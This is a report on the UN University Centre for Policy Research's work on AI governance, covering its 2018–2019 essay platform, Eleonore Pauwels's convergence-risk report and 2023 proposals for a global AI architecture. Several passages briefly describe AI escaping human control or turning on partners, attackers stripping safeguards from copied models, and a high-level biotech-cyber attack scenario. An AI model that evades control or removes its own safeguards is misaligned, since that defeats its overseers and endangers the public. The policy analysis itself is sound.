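# United Nations University Centre for Policy Research: Its Work on AI and Global Governance

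## The Centre and its AI and Global Governance platform, 2018–2019

The United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR, or the Centre) is a think tank within the United Nations system. It does research and training on policy questions that matter to the UN and its member states, and it advises both. Its headquarters are in Midtown Manhattan, near the UN Secretariat, and it has had a second office in Geneva since June 2022, according to United Nations University's *About UNU-CPR*. The Centre's many subjects include conflict prevention, migration, modern slavery and artificial intelligence (AI). It took up AI in 2018 with the AI and Global Governance platform, an online series of essays about how AI would affect relations between states and who should govern it.

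### Advice without the power to regulate

The Centre owes its legal standing to its parent, the Tokyo-based United Nations University (UNU). The university's *UNU Charter*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1973, makes it an autonomous organ of the Assembly, free to choose its research subjects, its methods and the people it works with. Its tasks are research, postgraduate training and spreading knowledge. The charter gives it no power to make rules for states or companies, inspect them or punish them. The Joint Inspection Unit (1981), the UN's inspectorate, noted that the university was meant from the start to be a system of academic institutions, not an organisation of governments. The Centre can therefore make recommendations, but governments have no obligation to follow them.

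The Centre opened in Tokyo in 2014 and took its present form in July 2018, when it merged with United Nations University's New York office. Any influence it has comes from its access within the UN. In the university's *UNU-CPR Strategy 2019-2021*, the Centre reported working closely with the Secretary-General's executive office and said that its staff briefed UN forums, including the Security Council. Because it serves no single UN department, its researchers are free to be blunt, but no department has to act on their findings. The university's dependence on voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and other donors also limits the Centre's independence.

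Other parts of the university also work on AI. United Nations University (2026) describes its Institute in Macau as a centre for digital technologies and sustainable development. United Nations University's *UNU Global AI Network* is a membership scheme for universities, companies and public bodies. Surasky (2025), in *New places for AI Governance at the UN*, names a newer, separate unit called UNU-AI.

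### From the Strategy on New Technologies to the platform

In September 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres issued the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies*, a modest internal plan for how the UN should deal with AI, biotechnology, robotics and similar fields. He wrote that engaging with new technologies was part of the UN's existing mandates and "not a new mandate", and admitted that many in industry, and some governments, did not see the UN as an obvious partner. He promised staff training, more outreach, a high-level panel on digital cooperation and more support for governments.

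On the last page of the Strategy, Guterres committed his office to work with the university on a "digital participatory platform" to gather views from many kinds of people on how the UN could better engage with them and with new technologies. He would then adjust the Strategy from time to time.

James Cockayne, who led the Centre, and Eleonore Pauwels, a research fellow there, announced the AI and Global Governance platform on 14 October 2018. In *AI & Global Governance*, Cockayne and Pauwels (2018) wrote that a mandate in the Strategy had spurred the Centre on. They opened a forum for invited experts on AI and world politics. This was much broader than what Guterres had asked for, which was close to a suggestion box about the UN's own conduct. They began by asking whether AI would leave the multilateral system standing, meaning the UN and the other organisations and treaties through which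 many states act together.

They worried that AI might shift power by concentrating control over information in a few hands or spreading it widely. Either outcome, they argued, would change how much states trust one another and how much citizens trust institutions. At least four of the five permanent members of the Security Council had already put AI at the centre of their grand strategies. This led them to the platform's central question: what role should states, corporations, civil society, international organisations and other global actors play in governing AI?

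United Nations University listed three themes for the platform on its site. The first, AI and the global order, covered how AI shifts power between states and how multilateral institutions respond. The second, the governance of AI, covered the search for rules that reduce its risks and spread its benefits. The third was the mapping of AI futures, in which contributors were to work through scenarios and the tensions among those who design, fund, deploy and govern AI.

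*The new geopolitics of artificial intelligence* (2018), a World Economic Forum article presenting the platform that same month, acknowledges that the UN is "in many ways poorly placed" to develop responsible governance of AI. It adds that large companies and powerful states may see little value in multilateral approaches to technologies they regard as lucrative and proprietary. These doubts apply to every proposal in the series.

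Pauwels led the project. She had spent ten years at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington. The Social Science Research Council's profile *Eleonore Pauwels* lists her as the Centre's Research Fellow on Emerging Cybertechnologies in 2018 and 2019. In a separate report, she argued that the gravest risks arise where AI combines with technologies such as biotechnology. She is easily confused with Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led the Centre's later work on AI and then, as United Nations University reported, left to become New York State's Chief AI Officer.

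Most of the essays came from outside the Centre. United Nations University's dated list, *Artificial intelligence*, includes titles on nuclear stability, predictive policing, AI in Africa, human rights law and technical standards. The contributors' essays discussed below all end with a disclaimer that the opinions are the author's own and do not necessarily reflect those of the Centre, the university or its partners. The essays show which arguments the Centre thought worth airing in 2018, and four bear directly on its central question.

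### An IPCC for AI

The most concrete institutional proposal came in December 2018 from Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the think tank The Future Society. He modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that assesses climate science for governments. The IPCC reviews existing research and reports what scientists know and how confident they are, but it has no enforcement powers.

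Miailhe (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, noted that countries differ in their attitudes to AI and in how strictly they enforce safety and ethical standards. In a 2017 survey by the consultancy PwC, people in Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa were roughly twice as willing as people in Britain, Germany and Belgium to let an AI robot perform major surgery on them. Because the largest firm in a digital market tends to take nearly all the rewards, Miailhe feared a race to the bottom, in which careful states, such as the European ones, fall behind in the short term and everyone has a reason to cut corners.

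He argued that AI resembles climate change in its complexity and uncertainty, and that the IPCC's work laid the foundation for the policies that led to the Paris Agreement. His remedy starts with an "IPAI", a large international group of scientists and experts that would give governments a common set of facts and benchmarks. It would be much larger and broader than the existing group of government experts on autonomous weapons. President Emmanuel Macron of France had already proposed such a panel in March 2018, and France and Canada announced plans for one at the beginning of December.

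Miailhe conceded that the IPCC has flaws. Critics have said that it assigns degrees of certainty imprecisely, is ambiguous where value judgments enter, and shows too little sensitivity to political, ethical and cultural context when it summarizes the science. These flaws had at times hindered consensus and hurt its legitimacy, and an AI panel would fully face the same problem of uncertainty. He also wanted closer scrutiny of "grey literature", the reports and articles that have not gone through a scientific journal, because writing on AI includes a lot of fear-mongering.

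Grey literature is a harder problem than Miailhe allowed. Companies hold much of the important information about AI or are the first to publish it, so a panel that filters strictly may lose its best evidence, while a lenient one depends on the firms it is assessing. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure the atmosphere themselves. A panel would also not resolve the race to the bottom he described, which is a problem of incentives. Two governments can agree on every fact about a risk and still each prefer that the other slow down first. Miailhe did not claim that a panel would be enough. He wanted "soft" instruments such as industry standards and codes of conduct alongside "hard" ones such as binding law. But his example of hard law was the European Union's data protection regulation, and he did not explain how a worldwide equivalent would come about. There is still a case for a panel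 as a first step, but not as a way to slow competition. When the Centre compared institutional models for AI in 2023, the IPCC was one of several.

### Whether the economic shock is new

Rohinton Medhora, then president of the think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, was more concerned with who gains from AI than with what governments know. His October 2018 essay in United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* series set out three paths to global governance, each for a different problem.

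The first path is ethical. Amazon had just dropped a recruitment tool after four years of work. The system had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, and it marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Since algorithms carry the biases of their data and designers, Medhora wanted a universal ethical regime for them, similar to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He granted that states often violate the Declaration, but said it guides national laws and gives critics a standard for naming and shaming. He also pointed to the International Court of Justice as a model for penalties. This is the weak part of the analogy, because the Declaration is not a treaty and the court hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

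Medhora's second path is taxation. Owning AI gives a few multinational firms rents, which are returns from holding something scarce rather than from producing more. He thought it right for the firms that own the technology to receive the profits, but he expected inequality to worsen unless governments taxed those rents. Because such firms can shift profits across borders, states would have to cooperate to collect the tax.

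The third path concerns development. Since the first industrial revolution, poor countries have grown richer by moving large numbers of workers into simple manufacturing and then making more valuable products. Medhora wrote that AI "upends this model" because routine work is the easiest to automate. He called the search for another route "the defining economic, social and security issue of our age" and suggested starting with technology transfer and providing global public goods, such as financial stability.

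Nicholas Wright, a scholar affiliated with Georgetown University and University College London, saw much less that was new in AI's economic effects. In *AI & Global Governance*, Wright (2018) wrote that "not much – so far, at least" suggested that AI would have a bigger economic impact than the industrial revolution or the internet. He argued that Uber drivers who lose their jobs to self-driving cars would be in much the same position as shop workers after the rise of Amazon. Health care, about 18 per cent of the American economy, would change slowly because of regulation and institutions. Retraining and welfare systems, built up to cope with industrialisation, could again handle much of the adjustment.

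Wright and Medhora are partly discussing different countries. Wright's examples come from rich countries with welfare states to adapt, while Medhora is concerned with countries that have not yet industrialised, where the first step towards industrialising may disappear before they can take it. "No bigger than the industrial revolution" also offers these countries little reassurance, given how far that revolution set some countries ahead of others. Medhora, however, gave no figures to support the claim that the old route was closing. They disagree about whether cheap labour still gives a poor country a way into world markets once machines can do routine work, an empirical question that neither essay settles.

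### Superintelligence and digital authoritarianism

Wright saw economic change as one of three distinct challenges for the UN, and thought failure in any of them would be catastrophic. Another was superintelligence, an AI that exceeds human intelligence and escapes human control. Writing in 2018, he thought it was probably at least a couple of decades away, and that there were limits to how usefully anyone could plan for it. He drew on the example of nuclear weapons, where diplomacy and luck had prevented war but diplomacy had not stopped North Korea from getting the bomb. He doubted that anyone could persuade American, Chinese or Russian leaders to stop AI programmes they considered vital to their security.

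The remaining challenge was what Wright called digital authoritarianism. Rigidly controlled societies had mostly stayed poor. He argued that AI lets a large industrial state make its citizens rich while still watching and censoring them, and China was building such a system and exporting parts of it, including surveillance equipment sent to countries such as Ethiopia, Iran and Zimbabwe. The equipment is dual-use technology, meaning it has both harmless and harmful uses. A camera network, for example, can manage traffic or track a minority. A government can therefore deny the harmful use, and Wright cited as an example China's rejection of UN allegations about the detention of Uyghurs.

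Wright wanted the UN to manage this rivalry while protecting human rights and "space for democratic societies". This is the hardest of his requests to reconcile with the UN as it exists, because China holds a veto in the Security Council and Wright accepted that outsiders could do very little to change China's course. Miailhe's approach also helps least here, since the two sides disagree about values more than about facts.

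### Who answers for the harm

Joanna Bryson, then a computer scientist at the University of Bath, argued in *AI & Global Governance* (2018) that no one can trust AI, because trust is a relationship between peers and AI is a set of techniques for building software. The rest of the essay is about liability and does not depend on that definition of trust. Bryson argued that no one should need to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that people can establish what it did and who is responsible.

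Bryson rejected the common objection that AI systems are too complex to be governed accountably because they learn and act with some autonomy. Banks and governments, she replied, consist of people who also learn and act autonomously, with brains more inscrutable than any software, yet societies have used records to hold these institutions to account for centuries. She also cited driverless cars. After each fatal crash, the world had learned within a week what the car had sensed, how it had interpreted the signals and why it had acted as it did. She therefore argued that developers should log who changed which code, when and why, record the software libraries, data and hardware they used, test systems before release and monitor them afterwards. They should be liable for any damage a system causes unless they can prove they took these steps.

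The scheme's strength is that a court can judge whether a model's makers took care without understanding the model's inner workings. Bryson opposed any legal personhood for AI, because punishment deters through the suffering of losing liberty, status or property, and a machine does not suffer in that way. An AI with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company", to which its owners could shift their liability.

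Bryson wanted local prosecutors to do most of the enforcing, supported by specialist regulators and international coordination. Here she and Miailhe differ, because mainly local enforcement gives firms a reason to settle where it is weakest, which is the race he feared. Her answer was treaties on common standards that each country then applies at home, as in the European Union. Both writers turned to European law for an example of binding rules, and neither gave one from the UN. Her scheme also offers little where the state itself runs the surveillance and employs the prosecutor, or where an AI system harms no one in particular but makes its owners very rich.

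The series also included the opposite of her view of personhood. Ziesche (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, suggested that the UN consider whether AI systems with moral status could take part in governing institutions, though he warned that a cooperative system might later turn on its partners. He also raised the idea of a UN body to verify limits on an AI race. It would be far stronger than Miailhe's panel, with powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

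### The end of the series

The latest known essay, United Nations University's *How Should UN Agencies Respond to AI and Big Data?*, dates from 4 September 2019. In it, Jolene Yiqiao Kong, Richard Burzynski and Cynthia Weber examined the case of UNAIDS, the UN programme on HIV and AIDS, and a prototype HIV test that plugs into a smartphone and gives a result in 15 minutes. They asked whether the device would help patients more than an ordinary home test, given that it might expose their HIV status. Of all these essays, it comes closest to the advice Guterres had asked for on how the UN itself should handle a new technology.

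In the summer of 2020, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Governance* (Cuillerier 2020) still described the platform as active, but the newest essay it cited was the one on UNAIDS. The Centre's 2021 posts in United Nations University's *Blogs* deal with Afghanistan, deforestation and refugee health, and none belongs to the series. The Centre seems never to have announced the platform's end. The most likely explanation is a change of staff. Pauwels's fellowship ran only through 2019, and United Nations University replaced Cockayne with David Passarelli as head of the Centre, though Cockayne stayed on as a non-resident fellow working on slavery and trafficking. The Centre's current page on the subject, United Nations University's *Governance of AI*, lists nothing from before 2023.

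## Pauwels on AI converging with biotechnology and other technologies, 2018–2019

Alongside her work on the platform, Eleonore Pauwels wrote a 76-page report for the Centre, *The new geopolitics of converging risks* (Pauwels 2019). It covers the dangers of AI combined with other technologies, which she thought the UN was badly placed to anticipate. The UN's library dates the report 29 April 2019, while United Nations University gives 3 January. April is more likely, since Pauwels was still calling the report new in May. She made much of the same argument in articles for the UN's magazine and the World Economic Forum.

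Pauwels uses the term "AI convergence" for AI combining with other technologies, creating abilities and risks that none of them had alone. In its summary of the report, United Nations University lists the other technologies as biotechnology, cyber tools, robotics, additive manufacturing (3D printing) and affective computing, which is software that reads people's emotions and responds to them. The report is about what this convergence means for the UN's prevention agenda, its effort to stop conflicts and crises before they break out.

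### From enhanced computation to risks between fields

In June 2018, Pauwels told Ashraf in *Artificial Intelligence and the Work of the UN* that AI alone is "just a form of enhanced computation" and that its convergence with other fields is what makes it interesting. She gave the example of searching for biomarkers, the measurable signs of disease in the body, which AI could do to identify new diseases and epidemics. But this would mean connecting biological laboratories, and she saw obvious risks in that. An intruder who broke into one laboratory might, for instance, reach the rest, a weakness that neither the search software nor an unconnected laboratory has on its own.

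In December 2018 Pauwels wrote in the *UN Chronicle*, the United Nations magazine, that the converging technologies were increasingly decentralised, beyond state control and open to many kinds of actors. She argued that this also spreads moral responsibility among developers, users and hackers, and called the result "atomized responsibility". The UN is an organisation of states, so it has no direct authority over most of these people.

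In *From drone swarms to modified E. Coli* (World Economic Forum, May 2019), Pauwels named genomic databases, nuclear facilities, supply chains, financial trading and political discourse as possible targets for attack, and said that most of these fields are "governed in silos". For example, an attack on the software that runs a biological experiment concerns both biosafety regulators and cybersecurity agencies, but each may assume that the other is responsible. Pauwels concluded that the multilateral system needed a shared way of looking ahead across all these fields.

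The claim about silos holds up fairly well, with one correction. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) mapped the treaties and institutions that deal with risks large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. They found that governance was fragmented and that no central body was empowered to foresee such risks or coordinate the response. But they also found that cyberwarfare had "essentially no governance" internationally, apart from a non-binding manual that only NATO members had endorsed and an agreement among six states. Better communication between institutions would not fill that gap. In biology, by contrast, experts already review new science and technology for the treaty that bans biological weapons, so their attention is not limited to microbes.

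Rhodes and Kemp cited Pauwels's report among a handful of earlier studies that, they wrote, gave "more of a cursory overview of governance". They said these studies relied on broad structures and scenarios and did not systematically check which hazards existing rules cover. The criticism is fair because Pauwels's argument depends on gaps in governance between fields, and showing that such a gap exists requires examining what the institutions in each field do.

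Pauwels described technologies slipping out of the control of states and into many hands, yet in the same *UN Chronicle* article she wrote that private companies own almost all the relevant data and have more of the know-how. Both can be true if a few firms build the tools and many people use them. Governments can regulate the few firms that hold the data, but they have to rely much more on early warning and on protecting likely targets when anyone can use the tools. The commercial laboratories in her best-known scenario are in between, because outsiders can use them remotely but a company still runs them and can check its customers.

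### Surveillance, forgery and "cyber-colonization"

Pauwels's *UN Chronicle* article begins with the benefits of these technologies, such as algorithms that diagnose eye disease in rural India, where ophthalmologists are scarce, and drones that carry vaccines to rural hospitals in Africa. The World Bank was building a system with Microsoft, Google and Amazon to detect when a food crisis was about to become a famine and to release money in time. For this reason, she thought AI would be crucial to the prevention agenda. But the same ability to find patterns in data about people also gives whoever holds the data power over those people.

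Pauwels called the resulting danger precision surveillance. Cameras, phones and fitness trackers record what people do, and genetic tests and medical devices record what goes on in their bodies. In UN News' *Artificial Intelligence raises ethical, policy challenges*, she called this network the "Internet of Bodies". Each database shows part of a person's life. When AI combines them, it can predict the person's behavior, and companies or governments can use the prediction to influence it. One of her examples was a doll, My Friend Cayla, that sent recordings of children's voices and emotions to remote servers, which led to a ban in Germany and a complaint to American regulators. Another was the collection of photographs and saliva from 5,000 school students in China, without their informed consent, for a database of faces and genomes.

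Her account depends on the technology working, but she later doubted that machines could recognise emotions. In 2018 she described affective computing as algorithms that "can successfully analyse us". In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Capture Technologies in Violence and Conflict Prevention*, a brief for the Global Center on Cooperative Security, Pauwels (2020) wrote that emotion recognition by machine "lacks scientific validity", though companies already sold it for uses such as predictive policing and assessing students. The lack of validity changes the harm more than it reduces it. Accurately reading remorse on a defendant's face would invade their privacy, but if a court relies on a machine that can't do this, the defendant may go to prison because of how their face looks.

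The second harm is forged evidence. Pauwels worried about deepfakes, which are AI-made images, sounds or videos that imitate real people. A fake video released on the eve of an election might show an official laundering money. Forged evidence of an incident between two states might lead to a real confrontation. She thought the lasting damage would be to trust between citizens and governments and among governments, and the UN cannot mediate without that trust.

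The cases Pauwels cited do not show what AI adds. In India in the summer of 2018, messages on Facebook and WhatsApp accused certain groups of abducting children, and more than 30 people died in the panic. In Myanmar, Facebook posts spread hatred of the Rohingya. She reported no deepfake in either case. The cases are strong evidence that online lies can get people killed, but because the lies did this harm without deepfakes, they are weak evidence that better forgeries would make much difference. AI may matter more by making it easier to produce lies in quantity and aim them at a particular group, and Pauwels did mention such targeted propaganda.

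Pauwels uses "cyber-colonization" to describe powerful states using AI and biotechnology to understand, and possibly control, the people and ecosystems of other countries. She expected states and large platforms to compete with each other for data, which she saw as the basis of economic, medical and military superiority. The term covers both economic extraction and control, which are rather different. A foreign firm that collects a country's health data and sells back medicines developed from it is extracting value, much as colonial trade did. Controlling the country's population is a much bigger claim, and her articles include no example of a state using genetic or behavioural data to do that to another.

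Pauwels thought poorer states would suffer first. According to *The UN and prevention in era of AI* (2019), a blog summary of the report, states that cannot build or secure these technologies risk becoming "ungoverned cyberspaces", from which others extract data and value. In May 2019 she added that terrorists and cyber mercenaries could operate from such places, so one country's weakness would endanger its neighbours. She wanted richer states to form partnerships with poorer ones to exchange data, talent, technology and security practices.

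The countries most exposed to attack may be those that connect their services faster than they can secure them. Weak defences make a state easier to attack, but a country with few networked laboratories and paper hospital records also has less for an attacker to corrupt. The interview with Ashraf, which also included David Li, founder of the Shenzhen Open Innovation Lab, offered a more hopeful view. Li described a cheap open-source device for detecting malaria that local entrepreneurs could build without training in using a microscope. He objected to treating AI like a nuclear bomb that someone must contain. Pauwels agreed with him about local invention and welcomed the "democratization" of AI, though this is hard to separate from the decentralisation she feared, because anyone can use an open design.

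### The four-step attack

In her May 2019 World Economic Forum article, Pauwels combined several of these dangers in one story. She began with a real experiment in which researchers made malware that added signs of cancer to hospital CT scans, convincingly enough to deceive skilled doctors. She called this data poisoning, using the term broadly to mean corrupting data to deceive the people or machines that rely on it. In machine learning, the term usually means corrupting the data from which a model learns.

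In Pauwels's scenario, attackers corrupt the instructions in an automated biotechnology supply chain, contaminating medicines. They then misuse a laboratory that customers operate remotely, making a common bacterium resistant to drugs, and release the bacterium. Finally, they flood social media with warnings about contaminated antibiotics, so that frightened people no longer know what to believe. She thought the worst damage would be the loss of trust in governments, laboratories, hospitals and the food supply.

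She introduced this as "a likely scenario", which is hard to defend for the sequence as a whole. If a group attempting it had a 50 per cent chance at each step, given success in the steps before, its chance of completing all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6 per cent. With 80 per cent at each step, the chance would be 41 per cent, and with 20 per cent, about one in 600. Nobody knows the true numbers, and the risk in any year would also depend on how many groups try, but each detail added to the scenario makes it less probable.

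But attackers do not need to complete the whole sequence to do harm. Contaminated medicines would hurt patients even if nobody modified a microbe, and false stories alone led to the deaths in India. If the four steps were separate attacks, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 94 per cent. The same guess about each step can therefore make the scenario look remote or nearly certain, depending on whether all four steps must succeed or only one.

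This reply supports the claim that the scenario is dangerous but weakens the argument about convergence. If single steps do most of the harm, then drug regulators, laboratories and social media companies can each guard against their own, and it matters less that they work in silos. For convergence to matter, one step must make another easier or worse. Pauwels's scenario has one good example. Once some medicines really are contaminated, warnings about contaminated antibiotics are partly true, and health officials will find them very hard to refute. The other steps are less closely connected. An attacker can modify a bacterium without first contaminating any medicine, and AI has little to do with releasing the bacterium.

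More recent worries about AI and biology have centred instead on models advising people who lack expertise. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain biological and similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These concerns fit Pauwels's general claim, that AI may put dangerous biological abilities within reach of people outside governments, better than they fit her story, in which the hackers already know what to do once they get into a laboratory.

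After leaving the Centre, Pauwels described a scenario with fewer steps in a paper on AI and information warfare. Someone uses generative AI to fake a biological attack with false scientific reports and deepfaked officials, people panic, and the health services cannot cope with the rush. The scenario needs no microbe or laboratory, which were probably the hardest parts of the 2019 version. It is also a better example of convergence, because the forgery works only on people who have reason to fear what biotechnology can do.

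### The Global Foresight Observatory

Pauwels's main proposal was a Global Foresight Observatory for AI Convergence. It would practise strategic foresight, the structured study of several possible futures to prepare for decisions. A team inside the UN would bring together public bodies and private companies, all using the same method. United Nations University's summary lists three products: scenarios the UN could use to develop strategies, a map of the people and organisations involved in each combination of technologies, and agreed ways of using innovation responsibly for prevention.

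As summarized, the observatory could not inspect a laboratory, demand a company's data or oblige a government to respond to a warning. Pauwels had asked for more a few months earlier in the *UN Chronicle*, where she wanted UN bodies to carry out foresight, negotiate norms, and provide monitoring and oversight. A body without powers of compulsion is easier to set up, and states that would never accept inspectors may accept a workshop. But it depends on companies volunteering what they know about their own weaknesses. Pauwels had pointed out to UN News that the big technology platforms both profit from personal data and guard it, and firms in that position have good reason to keep quiet about flaws.

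A shortage of warnings was probably not the main problem either. In her 2020 brief, Pauwels wrote that parts of the UN's conflict prevention system already seemed to suffer from "sensory overload", with more information than they could sift, and that the gap between warning and response still needed closing. An observatory could help if it told officials which few warnings to take seriously, but it would add to the overload if it only produced more scenarios. It could also work against the poorer states Pauwels most wanted to include. Rhodes and Kemp, who also wanted the UN to build up its foresight, noted that each new international forum puts poorer states at a disadvantage because they struggle to staff the existing ones.

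The UN seems never to have built the observatory. It has since taken up foresight in other forms, the closest being the *UN Global Risk Report*, which grew out of a proposal Guterres made in 2021 and uses data from 2024. According to IISD's *Inaugural report identifies AI, frontier tech as top risks in 2025*, more than 1,100 people from governments, industry, civil society and universities in 136 countries answered the report's survey. They identified 11 risks as both very important and poorly prepared for, including cybersecurity breakdown, harm from AI and other frontier technologies, and biorisks, which are all close to Pauwels's concerns.

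The report also contains four scenarios, but the UN began by asking people what worried them, whereas Pauwels began by asking how one technology could make another more dangerous and then told a story about it. A survey is useful for setting priorities because it shows where informed people feel unprepared, but it cannot show that they are right. The UN's categories also separate risks that Pauwels wanted to connect. AI and cybersecurity are in the technological group, while biorisks are in the societal group with pandemics and mass movements of people, even though an attack through a laboratory's software would belong in both.

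A newer tool tries to connect the UN's separate departments. UN DESA's *UN Global Horizon Scanning for Governance and Social Development* (2025) describes an AI system that the UN's economic and social department began developing with the UN Futures Lab in January 2025 and planned to launch across the organisation that December. It gathers what different UN bodies have written about emerging trends, answers questions through a chatbot and displays the links on a three-dimensional map. The UN's peacekeeping department welcomed it as a remedy for two problems in its own work, knowledge held in silos and too much information to make sense of. Pauwels had described both problems in 2019 and 2020. She had wanted companies to take part, but the developers trained the tool only on UN publications. It would therefore miss a risk that a laboratory had found but not reported to the UN, such as outsiders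 being able to tamper with its experiments.

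## Options for a UN role in governing AI, 2023

The Centre returned to AI in 2023 through a project on reforming the whole multilateral system. In March 2022 Guterres had announced a High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism (the Effective Multilateralism Board). Its co-chairs were Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. The Centre served as its secretariat. United Nations University's *High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2023) states that the Centre did research for the Board, drafted its report and handled the logistics. The Centre's researchers later developed the Board's recommendation on AI, building on text their colleagues had drafted.

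### A timeline for a global architecture

The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism gave Guterres its report, *A Breakthrough for People and Planet*, in April 2023. The board warned that the unregulated growth of AI posed "massive – even existential – risks" and found five faults in existing efforts to govern it. Regions set different standards, poorer countries had little say, and international bodies moved far more slowly than companies. States and armed groups could also use the technology for military purposes, and people working on development or climate often ignored what it meant for peace and security.

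The Board wanted governments to use the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting planned for 2024, to agree on a timeline for a "global architecture for AI". The architecture would give countries common definitions and standards for identifying and reducing global risks. Governments, companies and civil society would work on it in a series of dialogues under a new Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization. A scientific board would report regularly on AI. The Board also suggested a fund for research on existential risks.

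The Board had just complained of slowness, but on AI it asked only for a timeline. Deadlines help when states want an outcome and keep putting it off, but much less when they disagree about what the outcome should be. The AI timeline also carried no penalty for missing it. The Board's proposal on autonomous weapons did, since the General Assembly would take over the subject if the existing talks produced no draft rules by a set date.

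### The thirteen building blocks

In July 2023 the Centre held a workshop on the recommendation with more than 30 academics and UN staff. United Nations University's *Global Architecture of AI* lists two working papers submitted in preparation for the workshop. The Centre itself contributed a technical note dated September 2023. The note was partly advice to members of the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the AI Advisory Body), which Guterres had by then announced and which would give its final report in 2024.

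In *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues (2023) argued that the UN should lead on governing AI. They thought no state could regulate AI alone because it crosses borders, and that without the UN to coordinate them, national and regional efforts would overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. AI also affects the UN's own work. They cited an estimate that it could help with 134 of the targets in the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development agenda, and hinder 51. They also mentioned a deadly 2022 attack on UN peacekeepers in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which some blamed partly on online disinformation. UN agencies use AI themselves too, and national law does not bind them.

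These are good reasons for the UN to care about AI, but they don't show that the UN can govern it. A hospital has a large stake in drug safety but leaves the testing to others. The claim that states cannot act alone is also too strong, since the note borrows ideas from the European Union's draft AI Act, which a group of states was writing without the UN.

The note distinguishes three kinds of norm. Ethical norms, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, came first and set out what people expect of AI. Legal norms attach consequences to breaking a rule, and only a few countries were developing them. Technical norms come from standards bodies and deal with concrete problems, such as training data that represents only some kinds of people. Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors wanted a global system that covered all three and built on the ethical work.

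They identified 13 possible building blocks for such a system by studying the components of three existing bodies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the IPCC. Two of the blocks would contain the rules. A binding convention, based on UNESCO's recommendation, would state principles and obligations, while more flexible global standards and protocols would cover areas such as hardware, trade and open-source technology. Four more blocks would prepare and make decisions. An assembly of all member states would meet every one to three years and elect a governing council, a technical commission would send the council recommendations, and a secretariat would support them.

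Two more blocks, research scientists and the assessments they write, would supply evidence more often than the IPCC does. The remaining five would connect the system with the rest of the world. Regional commissions would help carry out the rules, capacity development would give poorer states skills and equipment, and sectoral coordination would link the UN agencies that deal with health, children and other subjects. A mechanism for coordinating with human rights bodies would advise, monitor and perhaps receive complaints. Invited organisations, including companies and civil society groups, would contribute to meetings but not vote.

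None of the 13 blocks is an inspectorate, and a state could join everything in the scheme without having to let anyone examine an AI system. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues took the council and the invited organisations from the IAEA but left out the inspectors, who are the reason most people suggest the agency as a model. Their convention would have some monitoring, and they wrote that a new body was not the only way forward.

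The note ends with four decisions for the AI Advisory Body. The first concerns agile policymaking, a term from software development, where teams release and revise code in short cycles. The convention would change rarely, but working groups would keep updating the standards, and scientists would publish assessments at least once a year. The note briefly adds that this might mean moving beyond consensus. That would ask a lot of states, which often sign treaties on the understanding that nobody can change their obligations without their consent.

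The paper favoured letting companies participate but giving only states a vote, because governments, unlike companies, answer to citizens. Coordination would mean fitting global rules together with regional, national and non-UN initiatives. The last decision was about scope, including whether to cover military AI and how to define high-risk uses. Leaving out military AI would make agreement easier but would exclude some of the most dangerous systems. The paper tentatively favoured separate, overlapping bodies but left the question open.

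### Regional organisations and human rights

Valère Ndior, a law professor at the University of Brest and a co-author of the note, gave more attention to existing AI rules. In *Addressing the Challenges of Creating a Global AI Architecture*, Ndior (2023) traced their fragmentation to four causes. Institutions define AI differently. Many regulate products that use AI, such as driverless cars or facial recognition systems, instead of AI itself. Some aim for a general framework of safety or trust, while others demand specific guarantees for users. Their instruments also range from good practice to outright bans.

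Ndior thought the UN was the best place to bring these efforts together, but he expected regional organisations such as the European Union and the African Union to keep writing rules that suit their own values and interests. In his view, a global body that ignored them, or left out poorer states, would push governments back towards regional rules or rival forums. He therefore wanted the UN to review regional work before designing anything.

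He saw human rights law as common ground. The European, African and American human rights conventions protect somewhat different rights, but all refer to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so UN guidance on AI might influence how regional courts judge it. This is a realistic way for a body without enforcement powers to affect binding decisions. But it would reach only countries under those courts, which do not include China, one of the two leading AI powers.

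Ndior also favoured a lighter institution than the one he had helped to sketch in the note. He supported the proposed Global Commission because it would be a forum, which needs no founding treaty, and could still define standards. He wrote that an enforcement mechanism would very likely guarantee regulation but was also the option most likely to keep states from joining. He preferred regular reports by states and companies, which independent experts could check. Companies can leave out information they want to hide, so the reliability of this system would depend heavily on how much the experts could examine.

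### Ten obstacles to governing foundation models

In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), Jason Hausenloy of United Nations University and Claire Dennis of Princeton University asked what the UN could do immediately about the most advanced systems. They concentrated on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Their main example was GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They listed ten obstacles to governing such models, in three groups.

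The first group arises while companies develop a model. Its inner workings are opaque, and it may have abilities that nobody predicted. For example, outsiders got Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce music by converting sounds into pictures. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model has none. The second group appears after release. People can misuse a model to spread disinformation or, in future, perhaps to design pathogens. Copies cross borders easily, and anyone who has one can remove its safeguards. The potential economic and military advantages are also so large that developers may neglect safety to gain them.

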